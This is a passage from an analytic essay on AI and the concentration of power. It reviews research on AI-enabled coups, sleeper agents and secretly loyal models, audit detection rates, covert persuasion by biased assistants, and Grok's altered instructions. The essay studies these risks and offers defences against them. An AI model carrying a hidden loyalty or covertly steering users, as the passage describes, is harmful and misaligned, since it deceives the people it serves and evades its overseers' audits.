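No dataset could replace the 3 per cent with a real figure. Researchers can list failed coups because they happen in public, but nobody has a list of the committees, companies and ministers who tried to accumulate power slowly and failed. The recorded gradual attempts are mostly ones that succeeded enough for somebody to notice.

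### Replacing the people who could refuse

Both routes depend on the cooperation of other people, any of whom might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They consider systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to do a soldier's work.

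They describe three risk factors, one of which is that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to a single person. In one of their scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tensions with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the country bought them.

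Another risk factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually control weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal triggers a hidden behaviour, but planting a loyalty that survives several generations and military testing would be much harder. A secretly loyal AI adviser could also influence decisions without a coup.

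The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security, and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into others' military systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system by 2030, if AI by then used computation as efficiently as the human brain. Since each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency. The copies would also need robots or human helpers for physical tasks such as occupying a parliament.

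Soldiers with fixed loyalties would not face the coordination problem that Singh describes. They would not wait to see which side was winning, so plotters would not need to bluff them and a king's broadcast could not change their minds. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, and infer that control of a fraction of a country's military might be enough. But on Singh's account, small forces often win because officers elsewhere expect them to win and stand aside. If the rest of the army were also automated and obeyed the government, it would not stand aside, and a small force would probably lose.

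Dean Ball makes a similar argument about taxation in *These Parchment Barriers*. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how a free society could adapt to advanced AI, though he says the views are his own. He writes that governments have always paid for their armies and officials by taxing people's work, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. A state that could tax data centres instead might not need to bargain with its people.

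Governments would still need people's cooperation for a long time before that point. Soldiers, engineers and legislators would have to buy, install and approve the systems that replaced human workers, and could refuse or insist on conditions. But each decision to automate may look harmless by itself, so resisting would be as difficult as resisting any other gradual change.

### Backsliding with better tools

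Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat democratic backsliding mainly as a route to a coup. A head of state with loyal AI systems throughout the government could watch opponents more closely, censor them and produce more propaganda. Exclusive access to advanced systems could also help the leader plan political strategy and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. They think this could end in an executive coup, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the law does not grant.

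These tools would affect both rates in the model of a governing party's advantage. Better propaganda and legal advice could make the advantage grow faster, and surveillance and censorship could reduce the share that opponents remove in each cycle. With both rates at 20 per cent, the advantage slowly shrank. If AI raised the growth rate to 30 per cent and reduced the correction rate to 15 per cent, each cycle would multiply the advantage by 1.3 × 0.85, or about 1.1, and it would double in seven cycles. Courts and opposition parties could use AI too, and if their systems were as good as the government's, both rates might rise.

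### Rules for models and for governments

To prevent an AI-enabled coup, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Developers should also:

- let several independent groups test whether models follow these rules
- audit the models, their training data and the code that trains them
- maintain security that even senior executives cannot bypass
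- share their most capable systems with several independent organisations.

Governments should require these measures in their contracts and eventually in law. They should also buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers would restore some of the officers' coordination problem, since a plotter would have to gain control of several differently built systems. It would help much less if all the suppliers followed the same specification, one that put the head of state above the law.

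Much of this programme depends on the people it is meant to restrain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while taking power. They reply that no single actor can remove certain safeguards, such as technically enforced terms of service, and that leaders may never consider seizing power if they never see a clear opportunity. This reply is reasonable for leaders who are only tempted, but less convincing for one who has already decided to seize power and has a majority in the legislature.

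Some safety measures might themselves concentrate power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam regards concentration of power as the greatest risk from AI and favours many competing developers, including some that release their models openly. He would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also advise against a single centralised AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. But sharing a system that can design weapons gives more people a chance to misuse it, so a measure that makes a coup less likely could make other harms more likely.

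### Forethought's estimates of November 2026

Forethought's newsletter later carried *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by nonplus, a pseudonymous poster on the discussion forum LessWrong. The paper tries to estimate how likely the different routes are, and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that its developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If the chance of both assumptions holding is only 50 per cent, the chance that they hold and lead to this outcome is about 12 per cent.

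Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, or roughly a third of the total. This figure is lower mainly because the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and stop it.

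Both of the largest routes can begin without a coup. An autocrat already rules at home and could gradually overtake the democracies through years of investment in chips, data centres and research, though he might then use force or threats to dominate other countries. A democratic leader and a company could also gain power gradually, through government contracts, emergency powers and the replacement of officials with AI systems, or they could prepare in secret and seize it in a week. Who is in charge therefore does not determine whether a takeover would be gradual or coercive.

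The reason for the low figure for companies is open to question. A government can stop a company only if officials notice the danger and are willing to act. A company that supplied the government's analysis and military systems might be hard to recognise as a threat, or too useful to punish. This would make a company-led route more likely, although the company would still need a way to deal with the army and the courts.

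The estimates come from the author's judgement, partly through a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. Such a model can keep the guesses consistent, but its result is no more reliable than they are. For example, if a takeover requires four steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the overall chance is 24 per cent. At 60 per cent per step it is 13 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 41 per cent. Few people could confidently say which is right for a world with superintelligence. The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total, because it comes with reasons that others can dispute.

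### From quiet control to open seizure

Gradual control can make a later seizure much easier. Suppose the growers' five persuade the other members to replace the warehouse padlock with an electronic lock, which saves the cost of a caretaker. The five choose the supplier and keep the codes. When they shut the doors in harvest week several years later, the other members have no padlock they can cut, and there is no longer a caretaker who might refuse to help the five. Similarly, in Forethought's scenario, a priority that somebody wrote into the robot soldiers' specification years earlier would determine whom they obeyed in a crisis.

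President Alberto Fujimori of Peru used both a coup and quieter forms of control. In November 1991 a decree let him choose the commanders of the armed forces and keep them in their posts past the usual retirement date. The following April, with the army's support, he closed Congress and suspended the courts. He then held elections for a new assembly, which wrote a constitution that voters narrowly approved in 1993. The bribes that Vladimiro Montesinos recorded at the end of the decade helped maintain a government that had used tanks to remove its main rivals. An account of only the bribes or only the events of April 1992 would miss part of how Fujimori held power.

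Those who seize power by force often try to make the takeover look like ordinary government. When the Zimbabwean army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home in November 2017, a general said on television that this was not a military takeover. The ruling party dismissed Mugabe as its leader, and he resigned after parliament began to impeach him. A court then declared the army's actions constitutional. In Tunisia, President Kais Saied cited the constitution's emergency powers when he suspended parliament in July 2021 and had soldiers keep its members out. Articles in the Journal of Democracy called this a coup and later concluded that it had crushed Tunisian democracy. A lawful appearance gives hesitant officers and officials a reason to obey and foreign governments a reason not to impose sanctions.

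The same approach failed in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, also citing his constitutional powers. Soldiers went to the National Assembly, but 190 of its members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law while people across the country watched live. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The vote gave officers an obvious reason to expect other officers to stop obeying Yoon.

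### Whether the gradual route is more dangerous

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, later argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could gradually gain control of the world's political and economic decisions without an AI-enabled military coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humans could lose their influence without any coordinated attempt to take it. If these arguments are right, preventing coups will not be enough. But they do not by themselves show that the gradual route is more dangerous than a coup. That also depends on how often people try each route, how often they succeed, and how severe and lasting the harm is.

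The gradual route probably attracts many more attempts than coercive takeover, because more people are in a position to try it and those who fail are rarely killed. Since the end of the Cold War, elected leaders have ended more democracies than soldiers have. But many attempts can still produce few successes. Twenty gradual attempts with a 5 per cent chance each would produce one success on average, the same as two coup attempts with a 50 per cent chance each. For attempts to gain extreme power with AI, nobody knows how many there will be by either route or how likely each is to succeed.

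Gradual efforts also tend to leave in place institutions that opponents can use, such as elections. Orbán kept holding them and lost one in 2026. Leaders who rely on seeming competent have a reason to avoid open violence, whereas a junta that has already used force has less to lose by using it again. In past cases, coups have usually done more immediate harm than gradual concentration, which has given people more time to respond, though with less warning that they needed to.

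AI could change this comparison by making either kind of takeover permanent. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that by replacing the need for humans, AI could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before them. The stability of such a state would depend less on how its rulers came to power than on whether they still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. An elected leader who had automated the army and the tax office over fifteen years could be as hard to remove as a general who had seized them in a night. The general would alarm everyone while he still depended on other people, but the elected leader might finish replacing those people before most of the public had a reason to object.

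## AI assistants and advisers as channels of influence

The five growers needed a contract form, a market report and a meeting to influence the other members of the clearing house. An AI assistant could do the work of all three for one grower in a single conversation. It can find the information she reads, draft the letters she sends, recommend a choice and, with her permission, carry it out. Whoever controls the assistant can affect each of these steps.

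### One request, five steps

Suppose a pear grower tells an AI assistant, "Find me a better way to sell my crop, and set it up." An independent buyer would pay her more than the clearing house does. But the clearing house supplies the assistant free to its members, and the five write its system prompt, the standing instructions an AI model receives before a conversation, which users don't normally see.

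| Step | What the assistant does | How the five could favour the house |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Decides what "better" means | Give convenience more weight than price |
| Searching | Chooses which buyers to look up | Put the independent buyer far down the list |
| Drafting | Writes a comparison of the offers | Dwell on the buyer's one late payment and mention the house's charges in passing |
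| Recommending | Names one option | Choose the house whenever the offers look close |
| Acting | Fills in and sends the forms | Renew with the house at once, but ask for six documents before leaving it |

In the past, she might have read about buyers in a newspaper, asked an accountant to compare their offers and paid a clerk to fill in the forms. If the newspaper had left out the independent buyer, the accountant might have mentioned it. The assistant does all three jobs, so nobody else checks the choice along the way.

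Slight favouritism at each step can add up. Suppose 100 growers would all do better with the independent buyer, but each of five steps turns away a tenth of those still on course to choose it. About 59 growers (100 × 0.9⁵) switch, and the other 41 stay with the house. An auditor who tested only one step would find a loss of 10 per cent.

The company that trained the underlying model has similar opportunities on a much larger scale, because it influences how the model describes buyers, parties and policies to everyone who uses it. The five can only instruct an assistant that serves their own members.

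### Few suppliers, and some of them preset

OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. In January 2026, the web analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received nearly two-thirds of visits to AI chatbot websites, down from almost nine-tenths a year earlier, and that Google's Gemini received about a fifth. These figures leave out assistants built into phones, office software and social media apps, where a default can matter as much as it does for search engines.

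In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's AI models on Gemini, including the models behind a new version of its assistant Siri. An iPhone owner who checks Siri's answer against Gemini's may therefore be consulting two products built on the same technology. In Europe, Meta's terms barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp from January 2026, leaving Meta's own as the only one. In February, the European Commission told Meta that it intended to order the company to readmit the other assistants during its investigation.

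### Selling books by conversation

Companies that run assistants also have an ordinary commercial reason to favour some answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and said it would label them and keep them from influencing the answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows through an experiment what could happen if a company let advertisers influence the answers.

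The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, with participants who noticed nothing scored as zero.

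| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

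Position alone made little difference, but the chatbot's words nearly tripled the rate. The warning and labels informed people of what was happening but did not clearly protect them, since the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could have been chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, so an owner who wants to stay undetected has to give up some influence. All five models in the experiment, each from a different developer, followed the instructions with similar results.

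The stakes were low, and people might resist more when choosing a mortgage or a candidate. Only about a third of participants kept their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead, but most of those who did still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. Customers who are content with a choice have no reason to complain about how they came to make it.

### Writing with a biased assistant

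A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

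Members of the same research group repeated the test with newer models and more serious topics, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and telling them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

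Suggestions that appeared mid-sentence also influenced people more than the same arguments presented as a list, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. One possible explanation is that people treat a thought they have half written as their own.

In these experiments somebody had chosen the bias, but Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied AI writing assistance without a chosen bias in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave them AI-written versions to edit until the text reflected their opinions. Writers changed the AI text only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written.

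The AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, and more alike. Most writers said they did not want to appear more extreme, but warning a new group that this would happen did not lead them to edit more or to choose their own text more often. Röttger and colleagues could reduce the unwanted changes by selecting among several drafts, but writers then liked the results less, so a developer that competes for users has little commercial reason to do this.

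Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all shifted readers' impressions in much the same directions. If politicians and journalists judge public opinion from what people write, they may think the public is more confident and more divided than it is. This can happen without any coalition planning it, and people cannot avoid it by switching suppliers.

### Arguing with voters

Other researchers have let chatbots discuss politics openly. In 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues gave about 300 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, and asked them to form opinions on little-known policies and divide a city budget. Participants given a biased chatbot moved towards its views even when those ran against their own party. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a particular candidate before the 2024 American election. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters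 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

Disagreement may help change people's opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31 per cent after talking to a balanced one. But the study had only 83 participants, so the difference amounts to a few people.

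In the largest study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss more than 700 political issues with 19 models. Extra training and well-chosen instructions made models much more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

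Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI with skilled people. It covered 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows changes in agreement compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

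| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The debaters typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

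The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation when unrestricted, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had misled them. A tired member reading the market report from the growers' five could at least put the page aside and check one figure, but it is harder to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

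The AI also persuaded people to act. In a further experiment, it competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

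A lasting effect of 1.9 points from one short conversation is impressive, but it is far from political control. The figure measures a change in average agreement with a policy, not a share of the vote. Participants were paid to take part in the conversation, and no opponent answered the AI's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the main difficulty outside a survey may be getting people to take part at all. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, so a persuaded voter may still stay at home. None of these experiments observed an election result or an office-holder becoming harder to remove.

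However, people may talk to the same assistant every day for years, and nobody has measured whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it. If the effect of every conversation faded as this one did, an assistant's owner would have to keep persuading people to maintain the change in their opinions. A company whose assistant people already consult daily could do that with little extra effort.

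Hackenburg and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments might get better systems than their rivals. Alternatively, everyone might have equal access, and developers would gain power by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigns that cannot afford canvassers, if the supplier allows its model to be used to make their case.

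### What Claude's users hand over

Experiments show how an assistant can affect volunteers, but they provide little evidence of how much people rely on one in ordinary life. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Its co-authors included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

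Researchers used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act in ways that do not fit their values. Severe cases were rare.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

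Mild cases were far more common, at around one conversation in 50 to 70. Even a severe-case rate of 1 in 1,300 would come to about 77,000 conversations a day on a service that handled 100 million.

In the worst cases, users asked Claude to judge their partners or to write their personal messages, which they sent unchanged. Some later wrote that the words had not been theirs. At the time, users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, so training models on these ratings could make the problem worse. The study also found that the rate of such conversations rose during 2025, but could not determine why.

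The study mostly measures the potential for harm, as inferred from text by a classifier, and seldom measures actual harm. It covers one company's consumer product, and that company analysed the data itself. In most of these cases the users had asked for the verdict or the script themselves, so the study does not show anyone using Claude to steer people. It does show that some people already accept an assistant's judgement on intimate matters without checking it, which the assistant's owner would need in order to steer them.

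### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented interventions in a widely used assistant concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

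On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI, the company that develops Grok, said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic, but did not say who. The company promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

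Because xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could see in July that the company had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler. The company apologised and said a faulty update had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts.

When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation that month, Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. According to a *New York Times* investigation published in September 2025, a new version soon named low birth rates instead. The newspaper put the same political questions to successive versions and found that xAI's changes had moved many of the answers to the right.

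In the same month, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its own origins. If that is right, a model can come to favour its owner without anyone ordering it to.

Outsiders caught these cases because Grok displayed its reasoning, the May instruction produced absurd replies, xAI had published its prompts, or Musk announced what he was doing. A preference that developers trained into a model would not appear in a published prompt. If it affected only close calls, as in the pear grower's comparison, it would not produce absurd replies either. The Grok cases show that such interventions happen, but not how many others have gone unnoticed.

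### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is deliberately planted in a model, unlike the preference that xAI described in Grok 4. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, contrasts secret loyalties with open ones, such as a published rule that favours the developer. Customers, journalists and governments can object to a secret loyalty only after they discover it.

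*Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which a company supplies the AI advisers for a council that oversees American AI development. Its systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and decide what information reaches the other members. When the president wants to block a merger that would benefit the company, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest. The essay calls this kind of harm epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interest.

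Nobody has shown that such a system is possible. Researchers have made small models that favour a chosen party in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only converse with these models could not tell them from ordinary ones, and direct questions never revealed the loyalty. The company in the scenario would need a model that judges for itself when and how to help the company, because nobody could foresee every merger and briefing, and it is not known whether anyone could build one.

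Auditors' success rates with planted behaviours are still modest. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator try to find them. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the most useful additional tool. It could make ten guesses each time and knew that there was something to find, which an auditor of a commercial model would not know.

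A more recent method tests for hidden behaviours by measuring how readily a model learns them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of the model to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden circumstance picks it up faster than one that does not. They tested a model that occasionally claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 per cent of the trainable part free to change, this behaviour reached 64 per cent of the level that unrestricted training produced. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that nobody had found in the model, the figure was zero.

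An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, and examples on a related subject can be enough. It could therefore help to find secret loyalties, since an auditor could work through a list of people and governments that a model might plausibly serve. But Kane and colleagues did not test it on loyalties or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor would also need the developer's permission to retrain the model.

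### Rules that developers write for themselves

Developers have begun to publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, treats the concentration of power as a harm in its own right. Like *AI-Enabled Coups*, it raises the concern that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether those gaining power use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. An absolute rule also forbids Claude from helping any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

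OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, addresses this influence mainly in terms of user autonomy. It forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda or to pursue certain aims, including revenue for OpenAI, for their own sake. The company also commits to not letting anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to erode civic participation.

The provisions on power in Anthropic's constitution fit a coup much better than they fit the pear grower's problem. A model might refuse to plan the arrest of a parliament and still describe one supplier a little too favorably, because no single answer looks like a seizure of control. The rules on honesty and hidden agendas are the relevant ones for this kind of bias. The constitution also says that Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, apart from harm for which Anthropic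 might be held responsible. Outsiders could test this by asking Claude for critical articles about Anthropic and about its competitors and comparing the results.

Published rules can help employees resist an order to slant a model, much as a constitution helps citizens in Weingast's model. But the developer writes the rules, trains the model, decides whether it has complied and can amend the rules at any time. Anthropic's constitution does not fully apply to some models the company trains for specialised purposes. A developer that wanted a disloyal model could leave the published rules unchanged and train the model differently.

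Audits could narrow the gap between the text and the model if the auditors were as independent of the developer as those in the Gujarat experiment were of the factories. The auditors would also need access to the training process and to the version that customers use. In the Grok cases, instructions changed overnight, so an audit in January would have missed what happened in February.

A user can also ask a second assistant. This works best if the second assistant has no stake in the answer, or an opposing one, as in the models of competing senders. The pear grower would learn a lot by asking an assistant supplied by the independent buyer. She would learn less from another developer's model if the clearing house had also written its instructions, since the five models in the book experiment all promoted what the researchers told them to. Asking twice also takes time and some suspicion, and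 most of the writers in the British study approved the first draft they were given unchanged.

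## Gradual disempowerment and the question of who gains

The pear grower's assistant misled her because the five had written its instructions. But the growers could lose their say in the clearing house even if every grower had an honest assistant and nobody was trying to gain at the others' expense. This could happen if the clearing house no longer depended on them, for instance because robots tended the orchards and AI systems sold the fruit. Writers who expect AI to gradually weaken most people's influence disagree about who would gain. Some think nobody in particular need gain, some expect a small group of people to, and others expect the AI systems themselves to.

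### Losing influence without an opponent

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term gradual disempowerment for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any coordinated seizure of power. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and states currently serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
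3. If AI makes them less dependent on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

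Much of the argument depends on the second step. The need for people's cooperation restrains employers and rulers. This restraint doesn't come from any law, so it can disappear without anyone repealing a law.

| | What people supply now | What could follow if AI supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, management and spending | Wages shrink as a share of income, so businesses have less reason to make what workers want |
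| Culture | The writing, talking and choosing through which ideas spread | Ideas can spread widely without doing people much good |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and votes | Governments can fund and enforce their decisions without most citizens |

Each decision to replace people with AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. A company uses AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors follow to avoid losing customers. A benefits office uses AI because claimants get answers sooner. Many of the people who lose influence also get cheaper goods and faster service, so they may welcome the change.

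People normally use one system to correct another. When the economy leaves some of them poor, they vote for a government that will tax the rich, and when the government abuses its power, journalists and protesters object. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these corrections at once. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for lobbying and favourable coverage. A government that depends on their taxes will hesitate to regulate them, which lets them automate further. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI may come to see all this as normal. Because the companies' advantage reinforces itself, it matters whether correction keeps pace, and the people who would correct it are losing the means to do so.

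Under gradual disempowerment, people might hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence while living better than before, or they might eventually be unable to afford food and land that AI-run businesses could use more profitably. The second outcome requires much stronger assumptions, including that governments would no longer protect people who could not pay.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the argument's starting assumption that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. It asks how anyone has established this, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. This is a fair challenge, but the rest of the argument can still hold with a weaker version of the assumption. Even if economies and states serve people badly, they may serve people worse once they no longer need them.

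### Living on AI as some states live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed a similar idea in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals have poor and badly governed populations. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to educate its people or listen to them. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put many governments and companies in the same position. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people, until a few at the top directed AI systems that did everything else.

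A hypothetical example shows how the incentive changes. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of all income in tax and is considering a school programme that costs $10 billion. If better schooling eventually raises wages by $50 billion, the government collects $15 billion in tax and gains $5 billion overall. If AI does most of the work, the same schooling might raise wages by only $10 billion, which brings in $3 billion in tax. The government would then lose $7 billion on the programme and could get a better return by spending the money on data centres. A government that cared about its people might still fund the schools despite the loss.

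The strength of this comparison depends partly on whether oil has such effects. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 with data that followed individual countries over many decades, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross then argued in 2014 that the harm appeared only from about 1980, after governments had taken over much of the oil industry from foreign companies. If they are right, the damage comes mainly from oil revenue going directly to rulers. For AI, the corresponding question is how much of the income governments would collect and how much would stay with companies.

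The effect could be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil states still need soldiers, teachers and officials, whom capable AI and robots might replace. But it could also be weaker, because companies can build data centres in many countries, while oil lies under one country's soil. This makes AI income harder for one government to monopolise.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. Kuwait pays its citizens generously but gives them limited power over their rulers. Both cases suggest that people can live well on income that doesn't come from work, but only Norway's voters can readily remove a government that stops sharing it. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions before the change comes. They also want AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and protection against AI disasters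 that doesn't require central control of the technology.

### A few people gain

In Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, people do seek power. It describes three dynamics that could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions.

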